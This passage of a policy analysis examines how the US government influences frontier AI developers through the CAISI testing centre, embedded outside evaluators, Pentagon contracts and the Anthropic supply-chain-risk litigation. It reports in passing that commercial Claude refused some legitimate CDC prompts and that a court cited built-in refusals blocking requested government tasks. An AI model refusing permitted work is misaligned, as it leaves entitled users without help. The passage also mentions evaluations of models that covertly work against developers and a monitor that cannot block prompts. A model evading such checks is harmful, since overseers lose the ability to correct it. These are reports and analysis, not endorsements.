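CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In April officials pushed out its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. The Washington Post reported that the White House was uneasy about his past at Anthropic, although he had given up his shares in the company to take the job. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has stood in since then. The administration has renamed the body again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

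CAISI has also stopped publishing its research. In June, Gizmodo, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reported on a directive that restricted CAISI's public reports. Concern was growing at the time that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. By August, Congress was asking why reports on the safety of particular systems had stopped. Withholding details that would help an attacker may be justified, but legislators who don't see test results can't easily judge whether the law needs to change.

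Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics or deference to the industry will influence its findings. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and more money, which is its most obvious need. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more support. The centre has no permanent basis in law, so a later administration could close it without asking Congress.

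Smaller developers and those that publish their weights have a different complaint. They were largely absent when officials presented the framework, and open-weight models appear to fall outside it. This could help them by leaving fewer hurdles as they try to catch up with the leaders, but it could also hurt them if customers come to prefer models that seem to have the government's approval.

The omission is awkward for the state because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish some of the strongest open-weight models. CAISI doesn't need anyone's permission to test those models, and it has published an evaluation of DeepSeek, but it can't download them until they are available to everyone.

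### What officials can do with a warning

CAISI tests AI models much as American safety officials crash-test cars, but those officials also publish the results and set standards that every manufacturer must meet. CAISI does neither at present. Its agreements give the government access to a model, but no power to direct how the developer builds it or to stop its release.

Defenders of access agreements reply that information makes other action possible. The executive order, for example, set up not only the review but also a clearinghouse through which government and industry coordinate finding software flaws and distributing repairs. If testers learn that a new model is very good at finding a certain kind of flaw, agencies, banks and hospitals can start repairing their systems before anyone can buy the model. This head start is worth having even if the developer changes nothing and releases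 the model on schedule.

A warning may also persuade a developer to fix the model, since a company that ignored one would look reckless if the model later caused harm. That pressure is weaker when the warning stays secret. Officials can also use other measures, as they did in 2026 with the directive on Anthropic's Fable 5 and in the events around the delay of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

The reply seems right, but information of this kind is only a base of power in Dahl's sense. If testers find a serious danger, an official above them must still be willing to make a demand and have some way to back it up. Without the tests, that official would have to rely on the developer's account of the model, so even a weak access agreement makes the stronger instruments more useful.

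### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the companies offered deeper access, though to private organisations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised that independent evaluators would work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI followed on 12 September, promising evaluators "employee-like access". Such evaluators could examine training and internal use, which a review just before launch does not cover.

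Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that already ran a joint business group with it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties. Anthropic also pays Accenture directly for its work. In October the company made a stronger appointment in METR, which would receive employee-like access and publish the results of its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The same announcement says that evaluators need independence, including financial independence from the developer. METR's team has six people. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs considers this far too few and contrasts it with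 the large teams of resident examiners who supervise big banks.

OpenAI's embedded assessment programme began amid a dispute over its dismissal of three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, OpenAI disputes this account and said at the time that it was committed to hosting outside assessors. On 16 November, it named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

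| Evaluator | Host | What it examines | Known scale or terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks from the company's models | Six people, employee-like access, published results |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Access to records and saved versions of the model from that run |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people, four months, two public reports |
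| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of the company's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's team has less access at OpenAI than an employee does. It may speak freely only with staff the company has approved, and must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with others. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the internal messaging system. OpenAI can also withhold material from Apollo for security, intellectual property or technical reasons. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo may publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish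 it independently.

OpenAI responds that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, describes the access as deep and says it covers some of the company's most sensitive models and tools. Apollo Research also won some protections. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential details, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain its own limits essential to the arrangement.

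The fairest verdict so far is probably Zvi Mowshowitz's. His *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to do this, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's September promise. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, is harsher in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), but the article does recall a telling precedent. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than that of human researchers.

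Under these arrangements, private evaluators may now see more of how Anthropic and OpenAI train and use their models than CAISI does. Officials can read the published reports like anyone else. They can claim little credit for the evaluators' access, because both companies promised it before 29 September, when they and four others pledged in a White House accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators. At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX will be a better test of the state's influence, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already committed themselves before the accord.

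## Defence contracts: what the state obtains as a customer

A paying customer can ask a developer for things a tester cannot, such as a version of the model suited to the customer's work. In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The stated aim was to develop AI agents for a range of military tasks (CDAO, 2025).

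### What a prototype agreement promises

The Pentagon used an "other transaction agreement", a type of contract it often chooses when it wants a prototype from a company that avoids ordinary government contracting. These agreements fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchases, and the journalist Jack Poulson notes that the government need not list them on its public spending website.

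An ordinary defence contract contains standard clauses on who may use the resulting software and on the government's right to cancel. In an other transaction agreement, the two sides negotiate both points. The four companies had trained their models with private money, and even the standard clauses normally give the government only a licence to software developed that way. The Pentagon would therefore have had to bargain for any claim to the weights.

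The Pentagon may spend up to $200 million under each agreement, but it promised far less. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, an entry in a commercial database of federal contracts, shows that the Pentagon initially committed $1,999,998 to OpenAI. By the end of March 2026, it had extended the work by a year, to June 2027, and added one dollar to that commitment. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) had contrasted OpenAI's award, which had a one-year deadline, with the Pentagon's usual big technology contracts, which have huge headline values, run for years and guarantee only a small part of the money. The database's figures suggest that OpenAI's agreement turned out much like those contracts, though the database may have missed later amendments.

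A company's larger reward is the production contract that may follow the prototype. If the company won its agreement in a competition and completes the prototype successfully, the Pentagon can order production from it without inviting other bids. HigherGov lists OpenAI's agreement as competitively awarded. The Pentagon can also cancel an agreement, as it did with Anthropic's in early 2026 during their dispute over permitted uses, according to WJXT's *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026).

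### Joint work on the models

Much of what outsiders know about the terms comes from a lawsuit that The Intercept, an investigative news site, brought with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. It obtained more than 400 heavily redacted pages of contract papers. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes an exchange of information. The Pentagon may brief the companies on missions, threats and its plans for AI, and may give them datasets for testing models on military work. The companies brief the Pentagon on how their best models perform and where they expect the technology to go. They also join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis, and forecast the dangers of models they have yet to build.

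These forecasts could let officials see further ahead than CAISI can, since CAISI needs a model to test, but the companies decide what to disclose. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that developers' forecasts have so far contained little evidence and have favoured risks that suit the developers, such as an AI arms race. She would rather rely on independent assessment. The Pentagon's CDAO did not fully answer when DefenseScoop asked whether and how it had vetted the four companies' models before making the awards.

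The exchange also lets the companies influence the Pentagon. All four agreed to give feedback on its strategy for adopting frontier AI, so they help it decide what it needs.

The Pentagon hoped that this collaboration would allow "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Refinement could mean adjusting the software around a model, changing the post-training of a military copy, or changing the model that the developer sells to everyone. The Intercept has reported no clause that gives the Pentagon a say over the model sold to everyone. However, later amendments added deliverables, and the government redacted their descriptions, so outsiders cannot rule out such a clause.

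Developers make military versions of their models, and at least one predates the 2025 awards. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, Anthropic's line of models for national security customers, since March 2025 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Under its $200 million agreement, Anthropic also offered to work with Pentagon teams to tune the model's output using the department's data (TechRepublic, *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’*). OpenAI offered custom models for national security "on a limited basis" (TechSpot, *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security*).

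Government customers are most likely to want a model adapted to refuse fewer requests, because a model that avoids questions about pathogens or explosives is a poor assistant for people who work with them. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem.

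The Pentagon asked OpenAI for something more sweeping, a model with "minimal refusal rates", according to a contract document described in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). OpenAI says that the document was an early draft, that it rejected the wording and that the Pentagon agreed to remove it. Several details count against this account. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the released papers is marked as a draft. A paper that OpenAI and the government both signed on 6 February refers to an agreed version with the same number as the document. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. However, a draft and a final version can share a number, and officials may have released the wrong file.

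The answer matters for judging the Pentagon's influence. If the clause survived, the Pentagon gained a say in how OpenAI trains a model in return for a fairly small order. If OpenAI is right, the company refused a direct Pentagon request about the model's behaviour and still kept the business.

Officials have since discussed going further, with a plan to let companies train military copies of their models on classified data in secure facilities, according to The Decoder's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. Models on classified networks can already process such data but have not been trained on it. The Pentagon would test the idea on unclassified data first, keep ownership of the data, and admit only company staff with security clearances. Owning the data is not the same as owning the resulting weights, but a copy trained on secret intelligence reports could hardly leave the secure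 site, so the Pentagon would have some control over that copy whoever legally owned it.

### Who runs a model on a classified network

The Pentagon grades computer networks by "impact level". Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified material, and level 6 covers secret material. Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems.

A developer that wants to work on classified projects first needs a security clearance for its facilities and a host that already operates on the secure networks. Anthropic's clearance took 18 months of vetting. Palantir, a defence software company, hosted Claude on the networks, and Amazon supplied the cloud service. Nicolas Chaillan, who founded Ask Sage, an AI platform that thousands of Pentagon teams use, told Fortune (2026) that the market for such intermediaries was worth about $2 billion. Anthropic said in a court filing, described in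 Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), that the Pentagon can test a model before it goes into service.

Once the model is running, the developer has little access to it or control over it. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, told a court that the company has no back door or remote off switch, cannot read what military users type, and can update the model only if the government and the cloud provider approve (*Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026)). Commercial Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a weaker monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.

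Anthropic had an obvious motive for this testimony, because the administration was accusing it of being able to sabotage the military's software, but the evidence has held up. In August 2026, after the government had backed away from its claim, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks any such access". The company's ignorance of how the military uses its tools also seems real. When Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei whether those tools had played a part in a US airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war with Iran, he said he did not know.

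The Pentagon therefore has more practical control over a deployed model than its contract suggests. The usage terms may forbid certain uses, but the court describes them as a purely contractual limit that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing. *Assets, Attributes, and Ownership* describes the weak position of an owner who cannot monitor its own asset. A developer is in that position when its model runs on a classified network, and the state can benefit.

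This hold weakens with time. A copy of a model that was among the best in spring may be mediocre a year later, and the Pentagon needs the developer's cooperation to get a newer one. Running a model also doesn't teach its users how to build another.

OpenAI may have kept a closer connection to its models than Anthropic did. An amendment dated 27 February 2026 allows OpenAI engineers to work inside military units, including the commands that direct operations, and help staff install and use the system. It also has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. The Intercept found no such section in the papers on Google and xAI, but the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks, which may contain one.

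### Eight suppliers and a portal

Until early 2026 Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to deploy AI on networks at levels 6 and 7, and added an eighth later that day. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists all eight: SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said it had been "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner".

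The announcement was partly a statement of intent. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies already had contracts while others were still settling the details (*Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). The Pentagon did not disclose when the models would be available or what, if anything, it would pay.

Military staff mostly use these models on a separate, unclassified platform called GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon opened in December 2025 to more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Over 1.3 million of them used it in the first five months, entering tens of millions of prompts. Use is therefore widespread but probably light, since even 90 million prompts would average about 70 per user, or roughly three a week.

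For almost nine months, the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal offered models from only one frontier developer, Google. Officials had said at the launch that others would soon follow, but *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok did not join Google's Gemini until 31 August 2026. All three are approved for level 5.

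This slow start is a reason to be cautious about the much-repeated claim that the military now needs less than three months to bring a company onto its secret and top-secret systems, compared with 18 months or longer before. Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic* attributes the claim to newer suppliers who spoke to Reuters. Anthropic's experience supports the older figure, and the newer one comes from companies that want the Pentagon's business. Approving a supplier is also only one step towards giving soldiers a working product. If the claim is accurate, though, the Pentagon will be in a stronger position in every later negotiation because it can threaten to replace a supplier within three months, although faster approval may mean weaker vetting.

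### How much the money matters

Anthropic stated in May 2026 that its annualised revenue was $47 billion. At that rate, it earns the $200 million value of its Pentagon contract in about a day and a half. This comparison overstates the Pentagon's importance as a customer, since $200 million was the contract's maximum value over two years.

| Pentagon money | Company's stated revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|
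| $200 million, the full ceiling | OpenAI, $10 billion a year (June 2025) | 2% |
| $200 million, the full ceiling | Anthropic, $47 billion a year (May 2026) | 0.4% |
| $100 million, the ceiling spread over two years | Anthropic, $47 billion a year (May 2026) | 0.2% |
| $2 million, committed to OpenAI by March 2026 | OpenAI, $10 billion a year (June 2025) | 0.02% |

A buyer that provides less than 0.5 per cent of a company's revenue cannot expect the compliance that the Pentagon got from chip makers in the 1960s.

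However, the money may be a poor measure of how much a contract matters to a developer. Government work can also bring prestige, security clearances, sites for data centres, and further orders, any of which might be worth more to the developer than the contract itself.

There is some evidence that government work brings suppliers prestige. News text carried by LexisNexis suggests that large corporate clients often see sensitive public work as a sign that a supplier is reliable. OpenAI also seems to want government users more than their money. In 2025 it offered ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 per agency, according to the federal government's purchasing agency (GSA, 2025). In September 2026 it waived its usual licence fee of $15 per user per month for federal, state, local and tribal governments and halved their usage charges (OpenAI, *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, 2026). But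 software companies commonly give discounts to get customers used to a product before raising the price. If that is OpenAI's plan, the cheap licences will strengthen its bargaining position against the state.

A security clearance is valuable mainly because competitors lack one. After 18 months of vetting, Anthropic was for a time the only frontier developer on classified systems. The Pentagon makes each clearance less valuable by admitting new suppliers in three months, giving up some of its power to reward a company so that it can replace that company more easily.

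Computing sites look like the weakest part of the argument. Michael himself has said that four companies are investing "hundreds of billions of dollars" in data centres, chips and power, while the Pentagon is "just catching up" (George Washington University). The government would own the data centres in the Pentagon's AI Arsenal plan and use them for its own needs.

Follow-on orders have been modest so far. US Cyber Command gave OpenAI a one-year training agreement worth $3.5 million in October 2025, according to HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HB00012690001*. The Pentagon committed the full sum, which is more than OpenAI's $200 million agreement had brought in by March 2026. OpenAI and xAI are also involved in rival entries for a $100 million prize competition on voice-controlled drone swarms (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*).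 Companies could win much larger orders if Congress grants anything close to what the Pentagon wants for drones and autonomous warfare.

The Pentagon can also take away a developer's private business, because defence contractors buy AI too. When it moved to exclude Anthropic, the company told the court that hundreds of millions of dollars in private contracts were in doubt in the near term. As the plaintiff, Anthropic had reason to stress its losses, and even $900 million would be about 2 per cent of the revenue it stated two months later. But that amount would still be several times what the company could have earned from its Pentagon agreement.

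The best evidence that defence work matters to AI companies beyond its price is that they gave up restrictions on military use to become eligible for it. OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024, and Google dropped a similar promise about weapons and surveillance in 2025. In June 2025 an OpenAI official still said the company's policies prohibited using its models to develop or use weapons. By 2026 its only stated limit on weapons was on using its models to direct autonomous ones. No contract is known to have required the first two changes, which came before the 2025 awards, and the money at stake explains very little. The companies may have been anticipating what a military customer would want, in which case the state influenced them without having to ask. They may equally have changed their minds about the threat from China, or followed one another.

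### Competition and dependence

A buyer with several suppliers can insist on its terms, and the Pentagon benefited from this in 2026. When Anthropic refused a condition, OpenAI, Google and xAI quickly agreed to put their models on classified networks. The Pentagon's position would have been much weaker if it had already spent a few years buying from only one supplier.

Even so, changing suppliers was harder than the number of willing companies suggests. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another is simple. But the replacement has to pass security reviews, and staff must rebuild the workflows they designed for the old model. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* cites Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, who worries that people will keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes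 while the new model makes different ones. According to ASIS International, the news site Defense One expected removing Claude to take at least three months, and the Pentagon allowed six. Staff and contractors told Reuters they were reluctant to give Claude up because they thought it was better than the alternatives. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the ban.

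The Pentagon also has less choice than a list of eight suppliers suggests. In July 2025 it had agreements with four frontier developers. By May 2026 its list had eight companies but only three of those four developers, since Anthropic had gone. Michael described Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as infrastructure companies, which mainly supply the machines that other companies' models run on. The eight are not all independent of one another, since Microsoft is a large investor in OpenAI and Nvidia backs Reflection, a young company that raised $2 billion in October 2025.

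The Pentagon could insist on a second supplier for chips, but nobody has persuaded OpenAI or Google to let a competitor produce its models. The Pentagon instead buys several different models and bears the cost of switching between them.

Models with published weights come closest to a second source, because any approved host can run the same model. Michael called the Pentagon's use of open-source suppliers "a new effort". Using these models would let the state keep the weights indefinitely, which the 2025 agreements do not appear to allow. Finding a good enough model is difficult, because the Pentagon is unlikely to trust the strong Chinese ones with its secrets.

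## Who decides how the military may use a model: the Anthropic dispute

The Pentagon urgently needed new suppliers in 2026 because of a dispute with Anthropic over usage terms. Anthropic wanted to keep two prohibitions, but the Pentagon wanted the law to be the only limit.

### From a contract clause to an ultimatum

By January 2026, Anthropic's rules for Pentagon use of Claude were looser than its commercial ones and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human decision. The Pentagon worked under these rules for about two years, during which it gave the company a top-secret clearance.

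In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to the department's GenAI.mil portal. Officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause that let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum on AI strategy that instructed officials to write "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Under such a clause, a developer cannot object to a use unless it is illegal.

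Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not the two prohibitions. Dario Amodei defended them in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He objected to surveillance mainly on legal grounds, arguing that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

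The dispute worsened when an Anthropic executive asked one of the Pentagon's software vendors about Claude's part in an overseas operation, which Michael took as a challenge to the operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an article on a conservative news site, identifies the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, citing press reports that Anthropic gave the court. Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection to Claude's use in the operation, and the court found no sign that the company had tried to stop it.

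Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors and would never let any vendor hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier from its own systems and from the work its contractors do for it. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile because they imply that Anthropic is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

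Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to do so. Hegseth then announced that nobody who did business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts, such as payroll.

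The Pentagon did the paperwork afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk assessment on 2 March, and Hegseth signed designations under two different statutes the next day. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying "we are very close here". Anthropic received formal notice of the designation the same day. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems within 180 days.

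### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of the ban. Sam Altman claimed to have secured the guarantees Anthropic had failed to get. According to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality*, he said OpenAI would limit mass surveillance and unmanned killing through its own usage constraints rather than in the contract.

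The two approaches fail in different ways. If the customer uses a model in a way the contract forbids, the supplier can sue or stop supplying new models. But the supplier has to find out first, and Anthropic could not see what military users typed. OpenAI's approach could prevent a forbidden use without anyone having to discover it, if OpenAI controls the safeguards and they work. If they fail, OpenAI may be unable to claim that a lawful use breached the contract. It is unclear from the redacted contract papers how much control OpenAI has over the safeguards.

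In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the business, which is a reason to discount his judgement somewhat, but he also knew what the Pentagon had been demanding. OpenAI lost a senior executive and received a protest letter from employees, and uninstalls of its app rose by nearly 300 per cent. The reaction shows that the deal damaged OpenAI's reputation, though few of the protesters could have known the exact terms.

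### Why Anthropic had to sue twice

Anthropic filed cases in two courts on 9 March. It challenged the designation under one of the statutes, 41 U.S.C. 4713, in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, because such challenges go directly there. It took its other complaints to a trial court in San Francisco.

The older statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates from 2010, when Congress worried that globalised production of information technology left the Pentagon open to attack. It concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions named foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements" as the sources of this risk.

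Section 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition is similar to the older law's, but it covers "any person" rather than an adversary and ends with "otherwise manipulate" instead of "otherwise subvert". Much of the litigation was about these differences in wording.

### The California rulings

Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on 26 March. It suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings and the designation under section 3252. The Pentagon could still stop using Claude and choose other suppliers by ordinary means.

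In her final ruling, on 27 August, she found that Anthropic did not fit the legal definition. She read section 3252 as aimed at covert acts and hacking, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on a contract term. If asking awkward questions or bargaining stubbornly could make a supplier a potential adversary, the limits Congress had placed on the secretary's power would mean nothing.

Hegseth had also skipped required steps. The law obliges him to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered, but his six identical letters to congressional committees discussed none. The Pentagon's rules require a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was also negotiating the contract. The government argued that his office had taken over such assessments for AI.

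More seriously, Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, violating the First Amendment. Michael had written that the company became an unacceptable risk partly because it was behaving in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The sanctions came one day after Amodei's public refusal. Lin also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting.

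The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence, and that it had kept negotiating after the company's public statements. The second point is reasonable, because officials trying to silence a critic would be unlikely to keep offering it a contract. Lin thought that officials had quietly sought a deal while making a public example of the company. She also relied on a government filing that claimed Anthropic could secretly alter its model whatever rights the contract gave the Pentagon. If so, accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have removed the risk, so it is difficult to argue that refusing them created it. The government's best answer is probably that the refusal revealed how far Anthropic would go to impose its own views.

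On the ban on all commercial dealings, the government conceded that no statute allowed it.

### The D.C. Circuit's decision

The D.C. Circuit had meanwhile refused, on 8 April, to suspend the section 4713 designation. It accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm but considered the harm mainly financial. It weighed this harm against the prospect of judges managing the military's choice of AI supplier during a war. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic's Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*, Anthropic was excluded from Pentagon contracts but could work for other agencies, and defence contractors could use Claude for anything except their Pentagon work.

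Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the order a "resounding victory for military readiness". *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*, in the conservative magazine National Review, disagreed because the judges had not endorsed the designation, which it called "plain old bullying". The court had said that Anthropic raised serious arguments, and it expedited the case.

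On 25 September the same three judges upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it; Trump had appointed both. The main argument ran as follows:

1. Section 4713 covers the risk that any person may manipulate a product's design or operation, so the supplier need not be an adversary.
2. To manipulate something means to arrange, operate or control it, which people can do without bad motives.
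3. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks and so manipulates how it works.
4. A defence system that relies on Claude might therefore fail when the military needs it.

Katsas had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", but he thought the statute depended on what a supplier does to its product, whatever the reason. RedState quotes him as calling manipulation by Anthropic a "certainty" rather than a risk. Anthropic couldn't reach a model once the Pentagon was running it, but that made no difference, because a refusal trained into the weights stays in the model wherever it runs. The decision's most important point for other developers is that training alone can make a supplier a security risk.

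Katsas had some evidence for the fourth step. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the opinion found that built-in restrictions had already stopped Claude from doing tasks government users requested. It also cited the disagreement over the overseas operation, which had left the Pentagon unsure how the model would behave. The majority feared that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". Lin had inferred little from similar evidence. The refusals described in her ruling came from the commercial Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, not from the military version. She also pointed out that the Pentagon tests each new model before use and had not explained why such tests would miss a hidden bias. But no test can cover everything soldiers might ask a general-purpose model to do, so her point about testing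 does not fully answer the majority's concern.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, an appointee of the first President Bush, dissented. She argued that Congress had passed the law to counter threats such as foreign sabotage and didn't intend it to apply to an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

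The wording partly supports each side. "Otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and lawyers usually interpret a general term at the end of a list in light of the items before it. Yet Congress wrote "maliciously" before only one item, and it replaced "adversary" with "any person". The breadth of the majority's reading seems a better reason to side with Henderson, because every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If OpenAI limits military uses through its own safeguards, as Altman said, it too manipulates its model in the majority's sense. The secretary must still find that an exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure would suffice. However, the majority accepted fairly thin findings on both points, so in practice much depends on whom the secretary chooses to designate.

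### How both rulings can stand

Katsas distinguished Lin's decision instead of rejecting it, because section 3252 requires an adversary and section 4713 does not. The same conduct can therefore be a supply-chain risk under section 4713 but not under section 3252.

The two courts disagreed about the government's motive. Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, regardless of what the company had said about AI policy. The courts reviewed different measures, and Trump's and Hegseth's posts were more obviously punitive than a formal exclusion from Pentagon work. But both cases rested on the same facts and record, according to Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' briefings.

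They also disagreed about procedure. The Pentagon had not given Anthropic the advance notice that section 4713 normally requires. The majority called this harmless because hearing from the company first would not have changed Hegseth's decision. That may well be true, since he had announced it on social media as "final", but the majority's reasoning rewards an official for making up his mind early.

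| Measure | What it covered | Position after September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | All federal agencies' use of Anthropic products | Permanent injunction against agencies' enforcement |
| Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings | All business between military contractors and Anthropic | Unlawful, and the government did not defend it |
| Designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | National security systems | Set aside |
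| Designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Pentagon systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon | Upheld, with a rehearing request pending |

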